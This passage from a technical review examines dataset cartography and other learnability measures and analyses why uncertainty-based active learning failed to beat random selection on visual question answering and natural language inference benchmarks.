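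The model may have memorised the disputed items during full fine-tuning, and a map cannot detect this because it measures predictions on the training data. Suppose that over five epochs the model gives a wrongly labelled item's label probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95. The model has memorised the label by the last epoch, but the item's confidence is 0.35 and its variability is 0.36, so it appears in the ambiguous region. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) likewise reports that mislabelled items had a lower mean probability than clean ones but a higher variance, especially in the second half of training. An unlearnable item can therefore leave the hard-to-learn region even though the model has learned nothing from it that applies to other items.

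Items that do stay there may have any of the five causes discussed earlier. A map identifies them as candidates for inspection but does not show which cause applies.

Some papers use "confidence" differently. Vassef and colleagues describe it as the average of the model's highest prediction probabilities, whether or not the top answer is correct. With two possible labels, the model gives the wrong answer for the hard-to-learn item in the first table a probability of about 0.95 in every epoch. Under this definition, the item's confidence is about 0.95 instead of 0.05, which moves it to the easy-to-learn corner. Top-answer probability needs no labels, so least-confidence sampling can use it, but it does not distinguish a learned item from one the model consistently gets wrong.

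Variability also differs from the disagreement that BALD measures, because it compares the model at different times, while BALD compares dropout passes through the model at one time. On WinoGrande's development set, Swayamdipta and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.39 between variability over epochs and the spread of the correct label's probability over dropout passes.

### Two other ways to measure learnability

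Pointwise V-information avoids the memorisation problem by testing the model on items it has not trained on. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define it by comparing two versions of a model. One version, $g'$, learns to predict labels from the inputs. The other, $g$, trains on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string, so it can learn only how common each label is. For an item $x$ with label $y$,

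$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

The result, in bits, measures how much the input helps this type of model predict the label. With three equally common labels, $g$ gives each a probability of one third. If $g'$ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the item scores about 1.4 bits. If $g'$ gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.7 bits, because the model would have done better without the input.

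V stands for a family of models, and the measure depends on what that family can extract. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example of encrypted text, which contains the same information as the original but in a form the model cannot use. The word on the black car is similar for a model that cannot read text.

Ethayarajh and colleagues looked at the lowest-scoring items in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and judged some of them mislabelled. One was "Cynthia chewed", which was labelled "ungrammatical" and scored −3.5 bits. On SNLI, scores from different random starts correlated above 0.85, and scores from different models correlated above 0.80. On CoLA, the correlation between models was only 0.40 to 0.65. Like a dataset map, the measure needs labels and doesn't show why an item scores low.

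The area under the margin is a tool for finding wrong labels. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, start from the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Writing $z_k^{(t)}(x)$ for the logit of label $k$ at epoch $t$, they average the gap between the stored label and its strongest rival over $T$ epochs:

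$$\text{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

If someone has labelled a photograph of a bird "dog", training on that photograph raises its logit for "dog", while training on all the correctly labelled birds raises its logit for "bird". The margin therefore stays negative for much of training. A correctly labelled dog of an unusual breed should have a larger margin, because training on the other dogs also raises its logit for "dog" somewhat.

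The method still needs a cutoff, which Pleiss and colleagues set by giving some training items a made-up extra label. Those items are certainly mislabelled, so their margins indicate what to expect from other mislabelled items. The method flags any other item whose margin is no higher than the 99th percentile of theirs. Training stops before the first reduction in the learning rate, to limit memorisation. A second run gives the extra label to different items, so that those used in the first run can also be checked. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, removing the flagged 13% of the training data reduced test error by 1.2 percentage points.

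Filtering by this measure works less well on text. *Training Dynamic based data filtering may not work for NLP datasets* (Talukdar, Dagar and colleagues, 2021) found that it removed mislabelled items but also many correctly labelled ones, along with useful information about language. Collective outliers could cause a similar problem. If a model cannot learn any question about written words, training on one correctly labelled question does not help it with the others, and their margins may be as low as those of mislabelled items.

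### Maps for large language models

Large language models often train on each example only once, which gives one probability per item, too few to calculate variability. Researchers can instead save checkpoints, copies of the model at intervals during training, and score every item with each copy. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggested measuring every few steps once training has stabilised. Steele recorded the loss every 100 steps and at the end of each epoch, for 39 measurements over five epochs. S2L, a data selection method that Qin and colleagues tested for comparison, trains a small model, records its loss every 500 updates, and uses these histories to choose data for a larger model. However, the larger model may be able to learn items that the small one cannot.

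Scoring items at checkpoints within a single epoch is not quite equivalent to scoring them after each of several epochs. Halfway through a single epoch, the model has trained on only half the items. Items from early in the epoch get most of their scores after the model has trained on them, while later items get most of theirs before, so their positions on the map are not directly comparable. Scoring every item at each checkpoint also takes extra computation.

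Qin and colleagues kept the epochs and ran additional training to draw the map. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with LoRA for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) instead of a single label, so they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For a correct response $y^*$ of $T$ tokens,

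$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t^* \mid x, y_{<t}^*)\right)$$

where $y_{<t}^*$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Averaging in this way stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but it can also hide an important error. Suppose a response has 40 tokens, and the model gives 39 of them a probability of 0.95 and the one that states the key fact 0.01. The score is still about 0.85, so the response could look easy to learn although the model never learned the fact.

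Qin and colleagues chose training data by favouring responses with high confidence and high variability, while penalising distance from the median of each. In one test, they took a random 30% of a pool of medical questions with known answers and used the map to keep half of it, or 15% of the pool. The resulting model averaged 51.0% on five medical benchmarks, compared with 48.6% for a random 15% of the pool and 53.1% for the whole pool. Preferring high confidence is the opposite of choosing the hard-to-learn third, which had worked well on WinoGrande. Qin and colleagues also state that their mathematical results don't provide a way to identify label noise from confidence and variability.

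Researchers also use maps to compare data from different sources. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) plotted training data written by language models alongside human-written data. On SST-5, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, most of the synthetic sets were easier to learn than the human one. For dependency parsing, the task of identifying grammatical links between words, the synthetic sets were consistently harder.

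Some newer maps do not use training history. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores several outputs for the same prompt and plots the mean of the scores against their variance. Low variance means that the outputs are of similar quality. It does not show whether a model has learned which one people prefer.

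## The visual question answering experiments

Early results on visual question answering favoured active learning. In 2017, Lin and Parikh started with 50,000 randomly chosen questions and added 2,000 at a time, 50 times. They compared random choice with entropy, BALD and a "goal-driven" function, which picks questions whose answers should reveal the most about the answers to a set of test questions. All three beat random choice. On the first version of the VQA dataset, the model needed 64,000 selected answers to reach 51% accuracy, 27% fewer than the 88,000 it needed with random choice. On the second version, VQA-2, it needed 19% fewer to reach 46% accuracy.

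The three functions outperformed random choice only once the model had trained on 30,000 to 50,000 questions, so a project with only 20,000 labels would have gained little or nothing. They also chose mostly the same questions. BALD and entropy shared 83% of their selections on VQA-2, while each shared only about 27% with random choice. Lin and Parikh had hoped that BALD would skip questions beyond the model's capacity, but it skipped at most 17% of those that entropy chose.

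In a further test, Lin and Parikh scored the model only on yes-or-no questions. Entropy and BALD did poorly because they kept choosing harder, open-ended questions. The goal-driven function chose mostly yes-or-no questions and did about as well as random selection from yes-or-no questions alone.

Two years later, Jedoui, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Multiple Correct Outputs*, found that the usual uncertainty scores had almost no advantage over random selection. Their model generated its answers word by word instead of choosing from a list. They tested least confidence, entropy and margin sampling, which picks items whose two most likely answers are closest in probability. After training on 30% of Visual Genome, a large set of questions about images, the model had a CIDEr score of 100.1 with random selection and 100.2 to 100.5 with the other three methods.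 CIDEr measures how closely generated text matches reference answers.

Jedoui and colleagues blame questions whose answers can be phrased correctly in several ways. A model that divides its probability among paraphrases looks uncertain even if it has learned the answer. Margin sampling kept selecting questions with answers such as "near the tall buildings" when the training set already contained six paraphrases.

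Their remedy measures disagreement between dropout passes in a space where paraphrases lie close together. They report that it was five times as cost-efficient as most existing methods on Visual Genome, but most of the improvement came from how the model was trained. The full method scored 118.7, while random selection scored 116.7 when the model was trained with the same paraphrase space. Better selection saved only about 11% of the labels, based on interpolation between their results.

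### Seven methods against random choice

Karamcheti and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2021, with five models and four datasets. Two of the models were logistic regressions that combined the average of the question's word vectors with image features, taken from a grid laid over the image in one model and from detected objects in the other. LSTM-CNN processes the question with a recurrent network. Bottom-Up Top-Down Attention (BUTD), which won the 2017 VQA Challenge, learns which detected objects to weight most heavily. LXMERT is a transformer pretrained on images paired with text. The public copy of LXMERT had also been trained on questions from the datasets in the experiment, so the researchers obtained a copy that had not.

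| Dataset | Items in the pool | Possible answers | Active learning compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Sports | 5,000 | 20 | Level or worse, with one exception |
| VQA-Food | 4,000 | 20 | Level or worse, with one exception |
| VQA-2 | 400,000 | 3,130 | Level or worse |
| GQA | 900,000 | 1,842 | Level or slightly worse |

VQA-Sports and VQA-Food are subsets of VQA-2 whose answers come from a list of 20 common sports or foods. Most successful tests of active learning had used tasks with few possible labels, so the two subsets test whether the thousands of possible answers in VQA-2 hindered active learning. The seed sets contained 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the pool. On VQA-2, a 10% batch was 40,000 questions, 20 times as many as Lin and Parikh used.

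The paper reports eight active learning methods, but one of the eight listed in the Karamcheti group's code is the random baseline, which leaves seven. Four are least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over dropout passes, and BALD. The other three are versions of core-set selection that measure distance by the question, the image or both together. Exact core-set selection on VQA-2 would have taken up to nine days per run, so the researchers compressed the features and updated the distances only after every 2,000 selections. Even this faster version was too slow for LXMERT. The core-set results on the large datasets therefore apply to an approximation of the method.

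The exception in the table is least confidence with LSTM-CNN, which needed slightly fewer labels than random choice on both small datasets. LSTM-CNN also had the highest training variance of the five models, so the difference may be noise. On VQA-Sports, starting from 500 labels, BUTD did about equally well with every method, and LXMERT did worse with active learning than with random choice. On VQA-2, active learning came closer to random choice when the seed set was half the pool, but it never did better.

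The design also weakens several common explanations for failure. A seed set too small to train a useful first model cannot be the whole reason, because larger seed sets did not produce an advantage. Near-duplicates within a batch cannot be the whole reason either, because core-set selection spreads out its choices. BALD and dropout entropy were meant to correct for overconfident predictions, and they failed too.

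### What the selectors chose

Karamcheti and colleagues suspected that the data was the problem, so they trained BUTD on all of VQA-2 and drew a dataset map. Between 25% and 30% of the items lay in the hard-to-learn region. They then sorted the items into four groups by the model's confidence in the true label and counted how many items each method selected from each group.

| Group | True-label confidence |
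|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 or more |
| Medium | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Impossible | Below 0.25 |

Least confidence and BALD selected a large share of "impossible" items early on and moved to easier ones only when the impossible ones were running out. Random selection drew from each group in proportion to its size. The impossible items made up a quarter to 30% of the pool of 400,000, or 100,000 to 120,000 items, enough to fill the first two or three batches of 40,000.

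"Impossible" is too strong a name for the lowest group, because the sorting ignores variability. Suppose the probability the model assigns to the correct answer is 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.90 over five epochs. The mean is 0.23, so the item counts as impossible, even though the model predicts its label with high confidence by the last epoch. Karamcheti and colleagues place BALD's choices in the lower middle and lower right of the map, where variability is higher than in the hard-to-learn region. Some of what BALD selected may therefore have been learnable.

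The researchers also drew 100 hard-to-learn items at random from VQA-2 and GQA and assigned every one to a group of collective outliers. The groups in VQA-2 were questions that require reading text and questions that require outside knowledge. The groups in GQA were underspecified questions and questions that take several steps of reasoning. If they sorted the items correctly, probably fewer than about 3% of hard-to-learn items fall outside these groups, since a larger share would usually have produced at least one exception in 100.

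However, an item's group does not establish why the model failed on it. The paper gives no matching count for easy items, and GQA's computer-generated questions are designed to test multi-step reasoning, so many questions that BUTD learned probably take several steps too. Annotators also often disagree on visual questions, so it is surprising that no hard item in VQA-2 needed a category for disputed answers. The paper classes "What does the symbol on the blanket mean?" as a question about outside knowledge, but people who know the symbol might still word its meaning differently. The model would then fail partly because the dataset stores a single answer.

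### Removing the items with low scores

If collective outliers make active learning fail, it should work better without them. Karamcheti and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They used the map of VQA-2 to multiply each item's true-label confidence by its variability.
2. They ranked all the items by this product.
3. They removed the lowest-ranked 10%, 25% or 50% of the pool.
4. They ran least confidence, BALD and random choice again on what remained, using BUTD.

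With half the pool removed, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller with 25% removed, and smaller still with 10%. The researchers conclude that collective outliers are responsible for the failure, and others later repeated the test on text.

The result fits the earlier calculation of how much unlearnable items reduce a selector's advantage. If a selector's useful labels are worth two to three random ones, and 27% of the full pool is unlearnable, the selector would tie with random choice if about 64% to 76% of its choices were unlearnable. Karamcheti and colleagues describe the early share of impossible items only as large, but a share in that range would be enough to explain the results on the full pool.

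It is less clear which items the test removed than the conclusion suggests. At most 30% of the pool was hard to learn, so when the researchers removed 50%, at least two-fifths of the removed items came from elsewhere on the map. If the hard-to-learn share was 25%, at least half of the removed items came from elsewhere.

Many of those other items were probably very easy. The product is low if either factor is low, and an item that the model learns immediately has almost no variability. The table compares three items.

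| Probability of the correct answer, epochs 1 to 5 | True-label confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.020 |

The filter removes the first item before the others, as intended. But it removes the second item, which the model learned in its first epoch, before the third, which is in the "impossible" group.

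Removing easy items is unlikely to have produced the improvement by itself. Uncertainty sampling would have skipped most of them anyway, while random choice would have used labels on them. Removing them should therefore help random choice more and narrow the gap between the two, but the gap widened. This makes it more likely that the removed low-confidence items had worsened the selectors' performance.

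Testing three levels of removal addresses only some objections. An improvement that grows with each level is unlikely to be an accident of one altered pool. The smaller removals also matter because all the examples removed at 10% or 25% could in principle have been hard to learn, so some improvement may have come from removing only hard-to-learn examples.

The largest improvement came at 50% removal, though. If the first 25% of the pool removed was all hard to learn, at most 5 of the next 25 percentage points could have been, so most of the items removed between those two levels came from other regions. If the first 25% already included many easy items, the smaller removals were not a clean test either. The pool also shrank with each level. The paper doesn't report results for removing the same numbers of items at random, which would have shown whether size mattered, or for removing only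 questions about text or outside knowledge, which would have tested the named groups directly.

The improvement also does not reduce the number of labels needed in practice, because the filter relies on a dataset map, which requires the answers to the whole pool. Karamcheti and colleagues present the removals as a tool for analysis, not as a selection method.

### Other reasons active learning might fail

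Doubling the number of VQA-2 labels from 200,000 to the full 400,000 raised validation accuracy by only 2%, so even perfect selection could have produced little gain in the runs with the largest seed sets. Additional data also brings little improvement on some current text datasets. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) fine-tuned models on portions of several datasets and found that accuracy usually levelled off at or before half the data. Random choice was often better there than selection by five measures of difficulty.

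A small gain in accuracy can correspond to a large reduction in the labels needed. If doubling the data adds 2 points of accuracy, a method that needs 19% fewer labels than random selection would be only about 0.6 points more accurate with the same number of labels, and one that needs 27% fewer would be about 0.9 points more accurate. Differences this small are hard to see on the plots for the full datasets, whose vertical axis runs from 20% to 100% accuracy.

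This may partly reconcile the 2021 results with those of Lin and Parikh, who reported savings of 19% and 27%, although Karamcheti and colleagues cite them as having struggled to beat random choice. Lin and Parikh found these savings with training sets of 50,000 to 150,000 questions. The 2021 runs that started with 40,000 questions passed through the same range, but in only about three batches. Lin and Parikh's selector could update its predictions after every 2,000 labels, and their model chose among 1,000 answers instead of 3,130. Neither study used the other's settings, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap in results.

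A high error rate might explain the failure without any preference for outliers. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, studied logistic regression on 21 datasets with two classes. They defined data efficiency as the number of random labels needed to reach a given error, divided by the number of selected labels needed. It was higher on datasets where the final error was lower, with a correlation of 0.79 between data efficiency and the inverse of the error. For a simplified form of uncertainty sampling, and under assumptions about the data, they also proved that with many labels

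$$\frac{1}{4\,\text{Err}} < \text{data efficiency} < \frac{1}{2\,\text{Err}}$$

where Err is the error that the model approaches as its training data grows. At an error of 10%, selection should be worth between 2.5 and 5 times as much as random choice. At 40%, the range is about 0.6 to 1.25, so the two should be roughly equal. The reason is that a model with low error is already sure about most of the pool, and random choice wastes labels there. A model with high error has few such items to skip.

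VQA models of that period made many errors, with accuracies of 46% and 51% at the points where Lin and Parikh measured their savings. Those savings correspond to efficiencies of 1.23 and 1.38, close to the top of the range for an error of 40%. The formula covers only two classes and a simple model, so it is not conclusive for a network that chooses among thousands of answers. But it predicts both the failure on the full pool and an improvement after removing items the model gets wrong.

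The two explanations are compatible, because unlearnable items are one source of high error. Under Mussmann and Liang's account, though, a selector could perform the same as random choice without picking an unusual share of these items, whereas the outlier explanation requires it to favour them. The counts of selected items therefore support the outlier explanation here.

Unlearnable outliers explain the results on the small datasets less well. Karamcheti and colleagues found fewer hard-to-learn items in VQA-Sports and VQA-Food, yet active learning still mostly failed to beat random choice. They note that the selectors still favoured the harder items available. On VQA-Sports, however, these were mainly items of medium or hard difficulty, which BUTD learned at least partly. The failure there therefore cannot depend on large groups of items that the model never learns.

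### What current models can answer

The four groups of questions describe what models could not learn in 2021. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, have changed a great deal since then, most of all in their ability to read text in images. The question about the black car would now be an ordinary test item, since *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists standard datasets for this skill, including TextVQA, which covers signs, product labels and digital displays, and DocVQA, which covers scanned documents.

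Models still miss text when there is a lot of it. *Found but Not Read* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, a question about images of 16 document pages, then asked it again with the same images plus 16 blocks of text that ordinary text-recognition software had extracted from them. Accuracy rose, even though all the added text was already visible in the images. When the researchers supplied the documents' exact text instead, all six models they tested improved on both tasks. The models therefore have more trouble finding and using the right passage among many pages than recognising letters.

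OK-VQA is a dataset of visual questions that require knowledge from outside the image. *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three general vision-language models and for BEiT3, an older model built for specific tasks. For each dataset, the "before" row gives scores without the paper's training method, and the "after" row gives scores after training with that method on VQA-2.

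| Dataset | Qwen2.5VL-2B | LLaVA1.6-7B | InternVL2.5-2B | BEiT3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA, before | 62.6 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 2.4 |
| OK-VQA, after | 64.5 | 63.7 | 61.0 | 59.1 |
| GQA, before | 72.1 | 68.4 | 66.5 | 59.1 |
| GQA, after | 79.8 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 61.5 |

Even these small models from 2025 answered most questions in both datasets. Training on VQA-2 raised the three general models' scores by about 7 points on GQA but by only 1 to 3 points on OK-VQA, which suggests that training on labeled visual questions does little to teach models facts they lack. The exact scores call for some caution because the measure weights each answer by the annotators' stated confidence. OK-VQA and GQA contain no such ratings, and the paper does not explain how the answers were scored without them.

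GQA contains both multi-step and underspecified questions, so its overall score does not show which of the two causes the remaining errors. Multi-step reasoning is still difficult in long documents. *SynthDocBench* (2026) found that questions combining evidence from text and charts were consistently the hardest for the models it tested. All six models in its error analysis did badly on the same 109 questions. Qwen3.5-VL-122B, a much larger open model than those in the table, came second overall with an accuracy of 0.655.

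Underspecified questions, such as "What is on the shelf?", can remain unlearnable however well a model recognizes objects. A more capable model can list every object or ask which one is meant, and either response might satisfy a person, but the dataset may store only "vase" and count every other answer as wrong.

Results on human uncertainty support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they first appear to. In VQA-2 and VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind people, annotators stated how sure they were of each answer. Lan and colleagues split the training items into three levels of certainty, made the groups equal in size and fine-tuned models on each. Training on the least certain items gave the worst results, and adding them to the other two groups lowered performance. The groups differed clearly on the paper's confidence-weighted measure, which favours a model for learning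 answers that people feel sure about. They also differed in how closely the model's probabilities matched the annotators' confidence. The differences in ordinary VQA accuracy were marginal.

For a current model, the hard-to-learn region of VQA-2 would probably contain fewer questions about short pieces of text and a larger proportion with disputed or incomplete answers. Someone who removed the 2021 outliers from a pool today could not safely assume that the remaining questions were learnable or that the removed ones were unlearnable.

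### Selection experiments on newer models

No one appears to have fully repeated the 2021 comparison on current vision-language models, but several newer studies test parts of it. Lan and colleagues included least-confidence selection among their baselines, using versions of Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL with seven or eight billion parameters. Their own method scored higher, but they did not compare least-confidence selection directly with random selection.

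They replaced their own selector with random choice and kept the rest of their method. The selector starts from a random 5% of the data with human labels and discards items whose predictions don't resemble those for questions that people were fairly sure about. On VQA-2, replacing it lowered the score from 76.8 to 72.2 for Qwen and from 77.6 to 73.5 for LLaVA. This suggests that avoiding certain items can help a modern model. But the model itself labels everything after the first 5%, so a bad choice adds a wrong label instead of wasting an annotator's time. The benefit might be smaller if people labelled the selected items.

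Two other studies report success with active selection, but each combines it with something else. In *CEAP*, Zhao, Huang and Li measured disagreement among five checkpoints saved during LoRA training of MiniCPM-V, a compact vision-language model, on medical images. Annotators labeled the items with high disagreement, and the model labeled those on which the checkpoints agreed. With 20% of the task's training data, the method reached 82.0% recall on open-ended questions, compared with 76.9% for random sampling and 85.1% for training on all the data. On questions with a fixed set of answers, its accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 79.1% and 87.3%.

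The method therefore closed about 60% of the gap between random sampling and full training. That is far better than any result on VQA-2 in 2021, but some of the gain may come from the extra labels the model made for itself. Medical questions are also a narrower task, which may contain fewer groups of questions the model cannot learn.

Zhou, Liu and Zheng (2025) studied question answering about three-dimensional scenes in *Learn 3D VQA Better with Active Selection and Reannotation*. They report reaching relatively high accuracy at half the training cost. Their method also has annotators relabel some items, which can correct misleading labels that selection alone would have to avoid.

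## Testing the explanation on text: natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model judges how one text, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, used this task to test whether collective outliers also defeat active learning on text. Their pool contained 60,000 items, 20,000 from each of three datasets. SNLI consists of short sentence pairs from crowd workers. ANLI consists of items that people wrote to make strong models fail, often about long encyclopaedic passages. WANLI consists of items that crowd workers and a language model produced together. The researchers kept MultiNLI (MNLI) out of the pool and used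 it as an outside test.

Each run fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 500 initial labels and then added 500 more in each of seven rounds, for a total of 4,000. The researchers repeated every run with five random seeds. They compared random selection with dropout entropy, BALD and discriminative active learning. Discriminative active learning ignores uncertainty and tries to pick a training set that looks just like the rest of the pool.

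No method consistently beat random choice. Mixing the three sources cannot fully explain this, because the methods did little better on one source at a time. With only SNLI in the pool, all four scored between 87.1% and 87.6%, and with only WANLI, random choice scored highest. On ANLI they all scored near 40%, where guessing would give about 33%, so the model learned very little about ANLI from 4,000 labels, however the researchers chose them.

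### Easy items first

Snijders and colleagues drew a dataset map by training on the whole pool, and sorted the items into the same four groups as Karamcheti and colleagues. Over the full run, dropout entropy and BALD selected more hard and impossible items than random choice did, as in VQA. But they started with easy items and moved towards medium, hard and impossible ones, which is the reverse of the order in VQA. The easy items never came close to running out, since 3,500 selections are less than 6% of the pool.

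The researchers suggest that poor calibration explains the early choices. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. After only 500 labels, the model's confidence is a poor guide to which items are difficult, so it chooses almost at random from a pool that is mostly easy. The smallest seed set on VQA-2 had 20,000 labels, which may be why the selectors there picked difficult items from the start.

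Other causes could have contributed. BALD at first selected mostly SNLI items, which are easier than the rest. The map also came from a model trained on 60,000 labels, and the researchers point out that items easy for that model may be much harder for one trained on a few hundred. The tuning method also affects which items are selected. *Parameter-Efficient Language Model Tuning with Active Learning in Low-Resource Settings* (2023) reports that with full fine-tuning, selectors chose more items that the model never got wrong after first getting them right. With adapters, which train only a small number of added parameters, they chose more items that the model forgot once or twice.

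Better calibration does not always make a failing selection method work. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) tested this on models that predict the formation energy of chemical compounds. On fluorine-containing compounds, which differed strongly from the training data, selecting by uncertainty did not beat random selection, whether or not the uncertainty was calibrated.

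Whatever the cause of this order, outliers may have hurt the selectors' performance in the later rounds, but not in the first ones, when the selectors mostly chose easy items.

### Removing a quarter of the pool

Snijders and colleagues then repeated the VQA removal test. They removed the 25% of each source with the lowest product of true-label confidence and variability, a filter that can also discard very easy items. SNLI is mostly easy, so it probably lost many such items. The table gives accuracy at 4,000 labels, with and without the removal.

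| Test set | Random | Dropout entropy | BALD | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.3 → 85.9 | 84.3 → 85.9 | 85.8 → 86.3 | 85.3 → 84.3 |
| ANLI | 37.9 → 37.8 | 38.4 → 38.6 | 36.1 → 36.9 | 37.3 → 37.8 |
| WANLI | 67.2 → 67.7 | 66.3 → 67.4 | 65.9 → 68.4 | 68.1 → 68.0 |
| MNLI | 74.4 → 74.2 | 75.6 → 77.8 | 74.3 → 75.8 | 76.6 → 74.6 |

Both uncertainty methods improved on all four test sets. Performance barely changed with random selection, and it got worse on three of the four sets with discriminative active learning. This pattern would be expected if outliers were the problem, because only the uncertainty methods had selected many of them.

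The size of the recovery is much less certain. On MNLI, the standard deviations over the five runs were 2.2 points before removal and 1.3 after it for dropout entropy, 1.6 and 0.9 for BALD, and 1.5 and 2.3 for random choice. The standard error of a five-run average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$. After the removal, dropout entropy led random choice by 3.6 points, about three standard errors of that difference, so the lead is probably real. But dropout entropy already led by 1.2 points before the removal, so the removal's effect is the 2.4-point increase in the lead, which has a standard error of about 1.7. For BALD the increase is 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. Neither increase is convincing alone. The agreement across test sets adds some support, though less than four separate experiments would, because all four results come from the same trained models.

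After the removal, dropout entropy's final score on ANLI was 38.6, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and random choice's was 37.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2. This is not a clear difference, though the paper also describes dropout entropy as clearly better.

The removal did not help as much as it did in VQA. The text experiment used only one level of removal and, like the VQA experiment, included no comparison with removing random items.

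### Hard items that teach and impossible items that don't

A more direct test is to train a model on the difficult items and see what it learns. Snijders and colleagues built training sets of 4,000 items, drawn equally from chosen difficulty groups, and trained RoBERTa-large on each set without active learning.

| Training items | SNLI | ANLI | WANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, medium | 85.95 | 36.85 | 68.34 | 76.16 |
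| Easy, medium, hard | 84.98 | 37.84 | 68.16 | 75.50 |
| Medium, hard | 76.32 | 39.11 | 63.56 | 69.82 |
| Easy, medium, hard, impossible | 79.12 | 38.41 | 64.52 | 73.52 |
| Hard, impossible | 33.57 | 34.00 | 45.89 | 32.69 |

Models trained on hard and impossible items learned essentially nothing. Their accuracy was at chance on three test sets. On WANLI it was 45.89%, which is no better than answering "neutral" every time, since nearly half of the test items have that label. Training also collapsed more often on this mixture, so the result may be partly because the models had no easier items to start from.

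Comparing the second and fourth rows better isolates the effect of the impossible items. Including them lowered SNLI accuracy by almost 6 points. Losing 1,000 useful labels should have lowered it far less, because the mixture still had 3,000 other items and SNLI accuracy rose only a little between 500 and 4,000 labels in the single-source runs. The impossible items therefore seem to have harmed training as well as wasting labels. They did not visibly lower accuracy on ANLI.

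Training on medium and hard items together gave the best ANLI score, 2.3 points above easy and medium items, but much worse scores on the other three test sets. The researchers conclude that harder test sets need harder training data, as long as it contains no impossible items. That holds for ANLI but not for WANLI. The paper reports that the medium and hard mixture averaged 54.47 on ANLI and WANLI, which would be the highest average, but the two scores in the table average 51.34, below the 52.60 for easy and medium items.

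The researchers also found this trade-off in what they call difficulty-stratified testing. They trained a map model on the test items, sorted the items into the same four groups and scored each group separately. Before the removal, random choice averaged 90.8% on easy test items and 42.4% on hard ones, while dropout entropy averaged 89.1% and 45.3%. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off, and it favours random choice when most test items are easy. After the removal, dropout entropy scored 89.8% on easy items and 46.5% on hard ones, so it kept its advantage on hard items and recovered some of its loss on easy ones.

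Before the removal, dropout entropy scored 18.8% on impossible test items and random choice scored 15.3%. The higher score is a doubtful advantage, because a model can get such an item "right" by agreeing with a wrong label.

Uy found that results on clean telescope data also depended on the measure. Uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy but lowered average precision by 2.2 percentage points. Average precision measures how well a model ranks one class above the other.

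### Why the impossible items differ between datasets

Snijders and colleagues read impossible items from each source. Those from SNLI and WANLI often had a wrong label or no clear answer. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a skier "on the edge of a ramp made of metal bars", the hypothesis is that the skier was on the edge of the ramp, and the label is "neutral". The model answered "entailment" with 98% confidence, and most readers would agree.

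Most of ANLI's impossible items had correct labels. In one, the premise gives a baseball player's birth date as March 1989, and the hypothesis is that he is in his forties. The correct label is "contradiction", but reaching it requires date arithmetic. Other items require finding one relevant fact in a long passage.

A difference in overall difficulty can explain this contrast even if the two datasets' labels are equally reliable. Suppose 3% of the labels in each dataset are wrong, and the model fails on all of those items, as well as on 2% of the correctly labelled items in the first dataset and 40% in the second. Wrong labels would then make up about 60% of the failures in the first dataset and 7% in the second. The paper gives examples of the difference but no counts, so the real shares are unknown.

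A dataset map cannot reliably sort these cases. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 MNLI items, explain each label, and later judge whether every explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still stood by their explanation. Ranking the labels by true-label confidence found errors with an average precision of 22.8, compared with 14.7 for a random order, 31.3 for GPT-4 and 46.5 for a count of the other annotators' approvals. All 500 items came from a collection on which people had already disagreed, which makes errors harder to separate from legitimate differences of opinion. Using the map to break ties in the vote count did help, raising its precision from 40.8 to 50.4.

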